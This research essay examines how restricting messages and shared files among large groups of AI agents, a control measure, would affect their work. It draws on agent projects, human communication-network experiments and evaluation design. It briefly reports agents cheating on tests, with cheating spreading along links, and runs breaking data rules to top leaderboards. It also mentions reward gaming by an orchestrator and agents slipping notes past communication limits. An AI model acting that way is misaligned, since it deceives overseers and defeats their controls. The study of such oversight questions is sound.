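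None of the changes Lin lists let workers message each other, so the message graph stayed sparse while the group improved a great deal. But Lin also made changes unrelated to shared state, telling planners never to let two parts of the tree decide the same question, giving merge conflicts to a neutral agent, adding several kinds of reviewer and building a new version-control system. Because all the changes were made at once, we can't tell how much the shared documents contributed.

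The new Grok run had far fewer merge conflicts than the old one, mostly because it made far fewer commits. The old run had more than 70,000 conflicts, and the new one had fewer than 1,000. But the old run made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new run's pace. If the new run kept up its own pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so conflicts per commit fell from about one to at most a half.

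The hierarchy also affected cost. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and cheaper workers cost $1,339, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both jobs, and the results were similar. According to Lin, a strong planner settles the difficult questions in advance, so weaker models only have to follow instructions. Such instructions may also reduce how much workers need to communicate with each other.

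### A compiler, a textbook and Fermat's Last Theorem

Three other large projects had agents build one product with few or no direct messages.

| Project | Agents and time | Direct messages | Shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler (Carlini) | 16, two weeks | None | Code, task locks, notes, tests |
| Textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | 30,000 short runs, one week | None | Code, issue list, reviews |
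| Fermat's Last Theorem (Martin) | 1,000, 28.7 hours | No separate channel | Code, database |

Carlini's compiler project also had no orchestrator. Agents claimed tasks with locks, as Cursor's equal agents did, but each task had its own lock. An agent was blocked only if it chose a task that another agent had already claimed, and it then had to pick a different one. This is probably why locks worked for Carlini's 16 agents but failed for Cursor's 20.

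It also helped that the compiler initially failed hundreds of tests, which agents could work on separately. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. The new test made messages between agents unnecessary, though messages might also have solved the problem if the agents had used them to divide up the files.

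The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux, and the code it produced ran more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner as saying that it resembled a competent textbook implementation.

Gloeckle and colleagues used agents to formalize a graduate combinatorics textbook, translating its definitions and proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Some agents wrote short pieces of code, others reviewed them, and a folder of text files listed open problems. After a week, the agents had formalized all 340 results the researchers had selected, at a cost of about $100,000. In total, 30,000 agents ran during the week, with hundreds at work at any time. Only about 12% of the runs ended with work merged into the project, though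 technical faults account for many of the rest.

Their account reports some failures that open files did not prevent. Agents defined the same data type three times in different chapters. In a harder case, agents wrote two definitions of one operation on tables of numbers, each wrong in a different way. Other agents proved whatever was true under the faulty definitions. When they found a false statement, they left comments and counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem back to the definitions. Every agent could have opened both definitions, yet the problem lasted until the researchers paused the run and had agents write detailed status reports.

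The system also kept no record of which tasks depended on which. Nearly 4,700 runs ended because something else had to happen first, and the software put those tasks back in the queue. When agents had to document what was blocking them, some, which Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", did little else.

A record of dependencies seems to have enabled agents to complete the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026, after dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents also duplicated work.

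The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent could ask which unproved statements were ready to work on and search for results that others had already proved. The improvement suggests that well-organized shared state was essential, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the platform also made checking proofs faster and a researcher gave occasional advice about priorities.

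Two months later, the thousand-agent team reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. Its agents had an ordinary database and decided for themselves how to organize it. They used a third as many output tokens as the September team and wrote a proof a seventh as long. They also had a newer model, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. The run shows that agents can do without a specialized platform, but the materials they received already contained much of the planning.

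The helpers were instructed to check with the lead when a task was unclear, but their listed tools include no message channel, so they presumably used the database. If so, a chart of direct messages would show no links, even between the lead and its helpers.

Direct messages have not disappeared from large projects, however. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work sent 2.7 million of them.

### Searches that hardly need shared state

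Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, offers a system in which an orchestrator creates subagents, gives each a task and collects their results. The current product allows up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. In one of Moonshot's examples, 100 subagents look for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The subagent studying chess channels can do its task without results from the one studying gardening channels. Moonshot presents keeping the subagents separate as a protection against groupthink.

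In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team trained the orchestrator to divide up work and left the subagents' model unchanged. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so the team rewarded it for creating subagents. It could earn that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the team also rewarded it for subtasks that subagents completed. The team reduced both rewards to zero by the end of training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

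On wide searches, the system scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.8%, on a measure that combines how many of the right items were found with how many of the items found were right. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. But the comparison was probably not at equal budgets, because the Kimi Team limited runs by their critical steps:

$$\sum_t \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

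Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number subagent $i$ takes. Of the subagents, only the slowest in each stage counts toward the total. If the orchestrator takes one step and 100 subagents then take ten steps each, the total is 11 critical steps, although the agents take 1,001 steps altogether. This is a sensible way to measure waiting time, but it leaves out most of the computing.

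These searches are good evidence that hundreds of agents can work with very little communication when their tasks don't depend on each other. We can infer much less from them about a compiler or a game, whose parts do depend on each other.

### How much weight the developers' accounts can bear

Most of these accounts come from companies describing their own models or products, and companies are more likely to publish projects that worked. The failures they report are some of the most credible evidence, since a company has little reason to invent them. The textbook project came from researchers at Meta, who used another company's model and released their code.

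The agents finished without many direct messages, but none of the projects included a comparison group that had the same models, budget and shared files and could message freely. We therefore don't know whether more messages would have helped the agents finish sooner or with fewer duplicated definitions.

The choice of work probably also makes messages look less necessary than they are for other kinds of work. Compilers, test suites and Lean automatically detect many conflicts and report them to whichever agent runs into them. If two agents write chapters of a policy report using incompatible forecasts, no program will detect the conflict, so one agent has to read the other's chapter or hear about its forecast. Even in the textbook project, Lean accepted three versions of the same data type because each was valid by itself.

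### Two readings of the same projects

These projects may have succeeded with few messages because large organizations need very little communication. On this reading, planners divide the work well, workers concentrate on narrow tasks, and a short report to the planner is enough. Alternatively, the agents may have communicated constantly through shared files, which replaced direct messages. The two explanations imply different outcomes if an operator also cut off access to the shared files.

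Moonshot's searches fit the first reading. The Fermat project fits the second better, since agents with an earlier form of organization failed and then succeeded with a better shared record. Cursor's experience is mixed, since its equal agents failed although they could all access the shared file, and its later planners needed both a strict division of decisions and better shared documents. For work with many dependencies, the second reading seems more likely, but no one has tested it directly.

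The most direct test would keep the ban on messages and gradually reduce the number of files each agent can read, while giving the group time to reorganize. If performance barely changed until agents could read only their own team's files, the first interpretation would be right.

Records of which files agents open would also help. If workers almost never read files outside their own part of the tree, closing those files to them would usually do little harm. But read counts can mislead, because an agent may look up the database format only once and depend on it for the rest of the project. The records would also need to show how agents used what they read.

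### What a limit on shared state would remove

Messages and shared files can each make up for the loss of the other, so removing both may do far more harm than removing either one alone. For example, an agent that needs to know about a design change might have an 80% chance of hearing about it in a message and, independently, a 90% chance of finding it in the repository.

| Channels open | Chance of learning about the change |
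|---|---|
| Messages and files | 98% |
| Files only | 90% |
| Messages only | 80% |
| Neither | 0% |

Closing the message channel lowers performance by 8 percentage points and closing the files lowers it by 18, but closing both lowers it by 98. An experiment that removed only messages would not show this combined effect. The hundred-agent consensus experiments, where agents had no shared file to get around a missing link, are closer to the last row of the table.

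An operator who restricts communication for safety may well want to limit access to shared files. The cheating in Vaid's experiments spread when agents saw their teammates' code in a shared record, so a ban on direct messages would not have stopped it.

The harm would depend on which part of the shared state the operator hid. In Lean, an agent can use a theorem after reading only its statement, because the computer has already checked the proof. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, and the September proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code. An operator could probably hide most of those lines from the agents who didn't write them and lose little, apart from techniques those agents might have copied. Hiding the statements would stop agents from building on each other's results.

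Ordinary software has a partial equivalent in interfaces, which describe what a piece of code accepts and returns. Agents that can read only each other's interfaces can still fit their parts together if the interfaces describe everything that matters. In a game, the interfaces often leave out information that agents need. For example, the agent setting a sword's strength needs to know how tough the enemies are and how often players find healing potions, but neither appears in the interfaces.

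## The same inference in experiments on human groups

Since the late 1940s, psychologists have studied how communication links affect groups of people. Like the researchers who study debating agents, they began with a few participants and short problems with one right answer. When they later tried harder tasks, longer runs and larger groups, the earlier findings about topology often did not hold.

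### Five people and a common symbol

Alex Bavelas at MIT inspired the first of these experiments. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) describes the best-known version, which became a journal article in 1951. Five students sat around a table with partitions between them and passed notes through the slots Leavitt had left open. Each student had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and everyone had to name the one symbol that appeared on all five cards.

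Leavitt tested four networks, with five groups of students in each. The circle is a ring, the wheel is a star, and the chain is a line. In the Y, one person is linked to three others, and one of those three is also linked to the fifth person. Each group solved 15 problems. The table gives averages across groups, except for enjoyment, which students rated individually.

| Measure | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
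|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The number of links can't explain these results. Of the ten links possible among five people, the circle has five and each of the others has four.

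In theory, the circle could match the other networks on either number of messages or speed. A group of $n$ people needs at least $2(n-1)$ messages, $n-1$ to bring all the information to one person and $n-1$ to send out the answer. For five people, the minimum is eight in any of the four networks. If speed matters more, a circle of five can finish in the time it takes to send three messages one after another, the minimum for any group of that size.

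But the circle groups never settled on a procedure. By the fourth or fifth trial, the four outer students in a wheel group had usually learned to send their information to the center and wait for the answer. Circle members mostly kept sending messages until they could work out the answer. When asked how their group could improve, 17 of the 25 circle members mentioned planning or organization, yet the five circle groups sent only 15 messages about organizing future trials, compared with 45 in the wheel groups.

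The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on messages. Students spent most of each trial writing and passing notes, and Leavitt concluded that the experiment had not really tested whether the networks differed in speed. Only the comparison of each group's fastest trial showed a significant difference.

### Harder problems reversed the ranking

In 1964 Marvin Shaw reviewed 36 experiments of this kind. According to *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023), he found that centralized networks such as the wheel did better on simple problems like finding a common symbol, while decentralized networks did better on more complex ones, such as mathematics, completing sentences and group discussion.

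One likely reason is that the person in the middle becomes overloaded, which Shaw called saturation. Comparing five short lists of symbols is easy, but in a harder problem that person has to follow everyone's partial reasoning while the other four, who could be checking it, wait for an answer. So a manager who had read only the symbol experiments would have chosen the wrong network for a group of the same size doing mathematics.

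The reversal doesn't hold reliably either. Reagans and colleagues had 77 teams of five identify tangrams, abstract figures that people can describe in many ways. The task was meant to be an unfamiliar and complex version of Leavitt's, because team members had to agree on names for the figures before they could compare cards. Some teams had a wheel, and some linked every member to every other. Others had two central members, called brokers, who were each linked to the other three members and, in some teams, to each other.

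From the correlations in the paper, we can estimate how many of the five members answered correctly on an average trial.

| Network | Links | Members correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 4 | 3.9 |
| Two brokers, not linked | 6 | 3.9 |
| Two brokers, linked | 7 | 4.1 |
| Full connection | 10 | 3.5 |

Fully connected teams did worst, although the task was complex. The researchers attribute this to those teams agreeing on names quickly but often choosing poor ones. Three of the six figures look something like a rabbit, so a team that adopts the first suggestion of "bunny" can't be sure which figure it means. Wheel teams developed a common vocabulary more slowly, but it improved their accuracy more. The differences are modest. Also, 32 of the 77 teams stopped before the last trial, although the researchers' analysis allows for this.

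Results from studies of teams outside this kind of experiment are also mixed. According to *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties*, a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams with 3 to 15 members found a modest positive relationship between density and performance. Other studies found that performance was best at moderate density, or that density made no difference.

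### Learning to organize

Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, separated two effects that the early experiments had mixed together. A network limits how a group can do its task and how easily the group can decide who does what. They found that restricting communication hurt groups mainly through the second effect, and that the differences between networks shrank once a group had organized itself.

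This makes sense for the symbol problem. A fully connected group has every link that a wheel has, so it can work like a wheel once its members agree on a center. In a wheel, only one person can be the center. Members of a circle must agree on a center and on who will relay messages, and none of them can discuss this directly with everyone else.

David Lazer, a network researcher quoted in Zenpundit's *Speaking of Utilizing "Tribal" Forms*, likewise concludes that fully connected groups can beat the wheel, and that the early experiments suggested otherwise because such groups usually used their links badly. In the terms used earlier for agents, the early experiments measured something close to the unreorganized cost, while Guetzkow and Simon's result concerns the reorganized cost.

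The distinction matters most when we compare a one-off task with a lasting organization. Suppose a restriction costs a group $s$ extra seconds per task for the first $k$ tasks, while it is still getting organized, and $c$ extra seconds per task after that. Over $N$ tasks, the average loss per task is

$$\frac{ks + (N-k)c}{N}$$

If $k$ is 20, $s$ is 30 and $c$ is 2 (invented numbers), a group that disbands after 20 tasks loses 30 seconds per task, while one that continues for 1,000 tasks loses an average of about 2.6. Getting organized therefore accounts for most of the time a temporary team loses. A lasting group will also keep losing 30 seconds per task if its work changes so much that it has to reorganize every 20 tasks.

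Time alone also doesn't guarantee that a group will organize. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Fully connected groups settled into sending everything to everyone, and star groups worked through the central member. But groups whose members could each reach several others, though not all, appeared completely disorganized. This result is discouraging for an operator who plans to remove some links more or less at random and wait for the agents to adapt.

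*Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962) reports that groups in identical networks differed in efficiency depending on which network they had used before, and that groups kept improving for longer than earlier, shorter studies had shown. An experiment that puts new groups into a sparse network may therefore poorly predict what happens when an established organization loses its links.

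### From five students to programming teams

*The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* (Mantei, 1981) used these findings to recommend structures for software teams, an inference much like the one from small debates to large agent organizations. One structure was a team of equals who exchanged code and decided by consensus. In another, a chief programmer made the main decisions and communication ran through a shared program library. The third was a tree, with a project leader above several senior programmers, each with a group of junior programmers below them.

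Mantei recommended the chief programmer for simple, well-defined work with a strict deadline, and the team of equals for difficult work over a long period. The tree suited large, fairly straightforward projects. It would do badly on work that is hard to divide, because small decisions about how two pieces of code fit together would have to go through senior programmers who deal with the project at a higher level.

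These recommendations were predictions from small-group research, and Mantei did not compare the three structures on real projects. They do depend on the type of task, unlike a general rule that sparse communication saves resources. Some of the reasoning is also specific to people. Mantei favored the team of equals for long projects partly because its members are more satisfied and less likely to quit, but dissatisfaction and quitting are not known problems with coding agents.

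### Searching for good solutions

Later researchers studied how groups search for good solutions rather than how they pool facts. A group that is searching can settle too early on a mediocre solution. These researchers call a network efficient if the average path between its members is short. In simulations that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007, a fully connected group did better on hard problems at first, but a group whose members had only local links did better in the long run because slower communication gave different ideas time to develop.

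In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with people and found the opposite. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 searched for the highest point on a hidden landscape. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose a location, then saw their own score and the choices and scores of three neighbors. Groups in efficient networks scored higher, even on landscapes with misleading local peaks.

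The two studies varied different properties of the network. Lazer and Friedman's fully connected group had far more links than their local one. Mason and Watts's eight networks all had 24 links, a density of 0.2, and differed only in how those links were arranged, with average path lengths between 2.20 and 3.87. Mason and Watts's result therefore shows the benefit of shorter paths, not of more links.

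Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that a difference in how individuals learn could produce both results. They simulated 100 agents, each with a solution made of 15 digits. In the hard version, the value of each digit depended on seven others, which creates many local peaks. At every step, an agent did the following:

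1. It looked at the solutions of three (or nine) of its contacts.
2. It picked out either the solution with the highest payoff (the best-member rule) or the most common one (conformity).
3. It switched to that solution if the payoff was higher than its own.
4. Otherwise it changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

When agents copied the best member, inefficient networks won. When they conformed, efficient networks won.

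To see why, suppose one agent is near the top of a small hill, with a payoff of 60, and another is partway up a much larger hill, at 40. If everyone copies the best solution they can see, a fast network soon moves the whole group to the small hill. In a slow network, the second agent may climb past 60 before it sees the first agent's solution, and its own solution can then spread instead. Under conformity, a new solution doesn't spread until several agents have it, so the group keeps exploring for a while even if communication is fast. Once several agents have adopted the better solution, a fast network helps spread it to the rest.

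In every network, conformity also gave higher payoffs than copying the best member. On hard problems, agents in a fully connected network did better when they looked at three contacts than when they looked at nine, so a group can get some of the benefit of a sparse network by having each member look at fewer contacts.

This reconciles the two results in principle, but Barkoczi and Galesic admit that they don't know which rules Mason and Watts's participants followed. Other work adds further conditions:

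- In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), people in a data science competition did better in inefficient networks in every trial.
- *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports simulations in which agents could either copy solutions or combine their different perspectives to find new ones. Inefficient networks were best when agents mostly copied, and highly connected ones when they mostly collaborated.
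- Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, found opposite effects within one task. In groups of 16, dense clusters of links led people to gather more varied information but to propose less varied theories.

Debating agents see no payoffs and often follow the most common answer, which is closer to conformity. Coding agents can compare test scores and copy whichever version passes the most tests. If they do, the simulations suggest that networks that spread information more slowly would work better for them in a long search, so even the direction of the effect might differ between a debate and a software project.

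### The landscape experiment with language models

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated Mason and Watts's experiment with 16 agents running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They used the same eight networks and 15 rounds, with 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty.

With the ordinary prompt, shorter network paths gave no significant advantage. The agents tended to start at the center of the map, and if all 16 test the same point, no agent learns anything from its neighbors' first results. When He and colleagues added one sentence telling agents to choose their first location at random, groups in the more efficient networks scored significantly higher, as the human groups had. Adding the sentence raised scores by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks.

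An experimenter who had used only the first prompt would have concluded that the topology didn't matter. The small debates may have the same weakness, since they also use copies of one model, which often make the same mistakes. But the experiment covers only one model, and because the number of links never changed, it can't show what a group would lose with fewer links.

The agents also made poor use of what they saw. They copied a neighbor's location with little regard for how well it had scored, and two statistical search programs with the same information scored higher. Both programs did better in efficient networks too.

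### What carries over from people to agents

The numbers from human groups don't transfer to agents. Leavitt's students took half a minute or more per problem mainly because they were writing notes by hand. An agent reads much faster, so it could handle more messages before being overloaded, but the center of a 300-agent star has 299 neighbors instead of four.

Agents also get organized differently from people. An operator can write a procedure into every agent's instructions, so the agents can start with the arrangement that the wheel groups needed several trials to find. Restriction should therefore hinder agents less than it hindered people, at least when the operator knows in advance what procedure the work needs. But unlike a student on the fifteenth trial, a newly started agent knows what its predecessors worked out only if someone wrote it down where the agent can read it. If an operator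 cuts off access to those records as well as the message links, the group could remain in the inefficient early period indefinitely.

The usual argument for sparse networks is that they keep different ideas from being lost. Shared training weakens this argument, because if copies of one model all start in the same place, as they did on the landscapes, there are no initial differences for a sparse network to preserve.

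The dependence on task and strategy is more likely to carry over, because it isn't specific to people. It appeared in simulations with simple rules as well as in human groups, and one sentence in a prompt was enough to produce it with language models. The rankings changed between tasks even among groups of five, so we should expect more changes between a six-agent debate and a month of work by 300 agents. We can't predict the direction of those changes from the human experiments, because their largest groups had 16 people and their tasks ended in an answer or a score, not in a product whose parts had to fit together.

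## How to measure the cost in a large organization

None of the experiments described so far cut communication links in a group of hundreds of agents building one product and compared that group with one that kept its links. Such an experiment is possible with current models. The meaning of its result would depend on what the experimenters vary, what they hold equal and how they score the work. The same choices determine how far to trust any study that claims to have measured how much restricting communication harms a large group's work.

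### What to vary

The inference from small debates could fail because of the number of agents, the strength of the model, the length of the work, or a combination of them. A factorial design tests combinations by running every setting of each factor with every setting of the others. A small version could look like this:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 300 |
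| Model | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Length of project | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Messages | Within teams of ten, plus team leads | Anyone to anyone |
| Shared files | Own team's files | All files |

These settings give 32 combinations. Let $C(N,H)$ be the cost of restricting messages among $N$ agents for $H$ hours. Size and length interact if

$$\big[C(300,24) - C(300,2)\big] - \big[C(30,24) - C(30,2)\big]$$

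differs from zero. Suppose the cost is 1 point for a small group on a short project, 2 points if only the group or only the project is larger, and 20 points if both are. An experimenter who changed one factor at a time would expect a cost of about 3 points in the last case.

The project has to grow with the group, or most of the 300 agents will have nothing to do. Every arrangement of links should also have the same time limit. In the consensus experiments, networks with longer routes had more rounds. Because a star and a ring can have the same density, a study should report how long the routes are as well as how many links it removed.

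Experimenters should measure a model's strength on the kind of work they are testing. Kim and colleagues gave three newer models the same score of 75 on their general Intelligence Index, but the models succeeded 45%, 36% and 34% of the time when working alone on web research.

Shared files need their own row in the table because agents can pass the same information through either files or messages. The experimenters also have to check that each restriction worked, since agents could get around it by leaving notes in file names or comments on code changes.

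### Equal budgets and equal tuning

Groups that use the same number of tokens can spend different amounts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) compared coding agents on one machine-learning task. At list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run through one agent program and $1.86 through another. Most of the gap came from the prompt cache, which lets a model reread stored text at a low price. Restricting links between agents changes what they read and how often they reread it, so it could change the average price of a token as well as the number of tokens. The fairest choice is probably to give every group the same budget in dollars, so that a group that saves money on reading can spend it on more work. The study should also report tokens and elapsed time.

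Both groups also need a chance to find a good way of working. Kim and colleagues kept their prompts the same for every architecture, which made the comparison cleaner, but they acknowledge that tuning the prompts might change the results. To measure the reorganized cost, experimenters could proceed as follows:

1. Give the free and the restricted group the same budget for trying out procedures on practice projects.
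2. Let the free group also try the restricted group's best procedure.
3. Fix both procedures and compare the groups on new projects.
4. Run the restricted group once more with the free group's procedure, to measure the unreorganized cost.

Step 3 uses new projects because practice scores are partly luck. If ten procedures are equally good, the one with the best practice score will look better than it is by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Researchers who invent a sparse design also tend to put more effort into it than into the baseline, which makes the loss from restricting communication look smaller than it is.

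### Scoring open-ended work

The easiest way to score a large program is with hidden tests, which the agents never see and software runs on the finished product. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored the results on a million flights that the agents had not seen. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Without those ten, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code.

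Someone therefore has to check the work for rule-breaking before comparing scores. This is especially important when an experiment tests the effect of links, because cheating spread along links in Vaid's experiments. A free group could score higher than a restricted one just because more of its agents had learned to cheat. Tests also miss whatever their writers didn't think of. In Cursor's database project, two programs passed every test although one had more than six times as much code as the other.

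Experts can notice some faults that tests miss, such as parts of a game that don't fit together or a report that contradicts itself. They would compare two products built from the same instructions, without knowing which group built which. But no expert can read a million lines of code, so they may miss faults deep in the program. Expert comparisons are also slow, and a study needs many. If experts prefer the free group's product 55% of the time, it takes about 780 independent pairs of products to tell this reliably from an even split. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one agent's reports had an acceptance rate of 21.4% and two other agents' reports each had a rate of 9.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant with 70 shared prompts.

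The scoring method can even change which system comes first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports two kinds of scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when scored against a list of criteria, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 in Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. The Elo gap is tiny, since Opus 5.5 would be expected to win only about 52% of comparisons. But researchers who can choose a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their design, so they should name their main measure in advance.

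A third option is to set a standard and measure how long each group takes to reach it, or how much it spends. This works well when every group eventually succeeds and final scores would show no difference. It ignores any quality above the standard, and runs that never finish complicate the comparison. Suppose all ten free groups finish, in 24 hours on average. Six of ten restricted groups finish, in 20 hours on average, and the other four are still working when the experiment ends at 60 hours. Comparing the two averages would make the restricted groups look faster, so the analysis has to count the unfinished runs as taking at least 60 hours.

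### How many tasks a small difference needs

Suppose the free group completes 66% of tasks in the long run and the restricted group 64%. If each group works on its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks each one needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates. The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 if we accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding a real one. This gives $7.85 \times 0.455 / 0.0004$, or about 8,900 tasks per group. A difference of ten points, 66% against 56%, would need only about 370.

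Giving both groups the same tasks reduces the number, because some tasks are hard for everyone and that source of variation cancels out. If the two groups' results on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, the experiment needs about $1 - \rho$ times as many tasks. A correlation of 0.5 would cut 8,900 to about 4,500. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for all comparisons between models. (The worked example there puts the reduction in variance at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half.)

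A correlation that high may be hard to reach, because the same group can succeed at a task one day and fail the next. Miller's formula separates this luck from differences between tasks:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the groups varies from task to task. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each group's results vary by luck, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are how many times each group attempts each task. The table assumes that luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance in results, and that the groups' true chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks.

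| Design | Tasks | Runs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each group | 8,900 per group | 8,900 |
| Same tasks, one attempt | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| Same tasks, ten attempts | 890 | 8,900 |

Repeating each task greatly reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. Repetition is therefore better when good tasks are scarce, and new tasks are better when runs are expensive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does, so the assumption in the table is reasonable, at least for short questions.

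Real studies of agents are often far smaller. Kim and colleagues ran 20 tasks for each combination of model and architecture on their two software benchmarks, so each result is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 agents fixed 55% of the bugs when fully connected and 30% when they had no links, with intervals of 35% to 75% and 10% to 50%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 30 points, which is too wide to rule out no difference. Even with 94 paired questions, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) could not distinguish between the two designs in seven of the ten pairs it compared.

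### What a few long runs can detect

Long projects can be run only a few times, and the results may vary a great deal between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0 in one attempt at a long office task and 0.679 in another, although the software started in the same state both times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents attempt 500 software tasks ten times each and found that repeated attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. They expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences affect everything that follows, but they did not test this. In a group of 300 agents, individual luck might average out, or one bad early decision might spread to everyone, and finding out which happens would require a pilot study.

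If each run gets a score out of 100 and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time is roughly:

| Runs per group | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 46 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 40 | 13 |
| 160 | 6 |

So a study with three long runs per group can detect a very large loss but not a moderate one. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, distinguishing the agents would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each, and comparisons of three runs put the weaker agent ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

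Experimenters can reduce the variation by giving both groups the same start, as Li and colleagues did with the opening answers of their debates. They could let one organization work for 12 hours, copy its files and the agents' histories, and then run one copy with all its links and the other with few. The result would apply to restrictions that begin partway through a project. It would underestimate the harm of restricting a group from the beginning, because both copies keep the agreements made while the agents could talk freely.

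### Showing that the cost is small

A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that restriction doesn't hurt performance, since a small or noisy experiment will usually find none. To show that, researchers should decide before they start the largest loss they would consider negligible, and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. If the true completion rate is about 65% in both groups, ruling out a loss of 2 percentage points takes about 7,000 tasks per group without pairing, and ruling out 5 points takes about 1,100. For long runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, ruling out even a 10-point loss takes about 50 runs per group.

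*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Kaplan that combines such limits with two checks that would also work here. The first compares two samples produced under identical conditions, such as two sets of free groups, where any difference must be noise. The second introduces a known effect, such as cutting off the only agent with the database password, to confirm that the experiment can detect a loss. These checks would also reveal margins of error that are too narrow. The paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, in which case the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported.

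### What the experiment would cost

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. OpenAI charges $2, $10 and $0.20 for the same categories for GPT-6 Sol. The estimate below assumes that each agent processes 3 million tokens an hour, of which 90% come from the cache, 7% are new input and 3% are output. These usage figures are guesses, but they put the cost of a four-hour run with 300 Fable agents at about $7,000, within the range of $1,339 to $10,565 that Cursor reported for its four-hour database runs.

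| Agents | Hours | One run, GPT-6 Sol | One run, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | $110 | $350 |
| 30 | 24 | $1,300 | $4,200 |
| 300 | 2 | $1,100 | $3,500 |
| 300 | 24 | $13,400 | $41,900 |

Ten runs of each of the 32 combinations would cost about $2.6 million, 84% of it for the longest runs of the largest groups. Spending the same amount on tuning would double the total. Without the cache, the 320 runs would cost about $11.5 million. Replacing Fable with GPT-6 Astra, at the prices of $10, $50 and $1 given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, would make the runs on the stronger model cost about 60% more.

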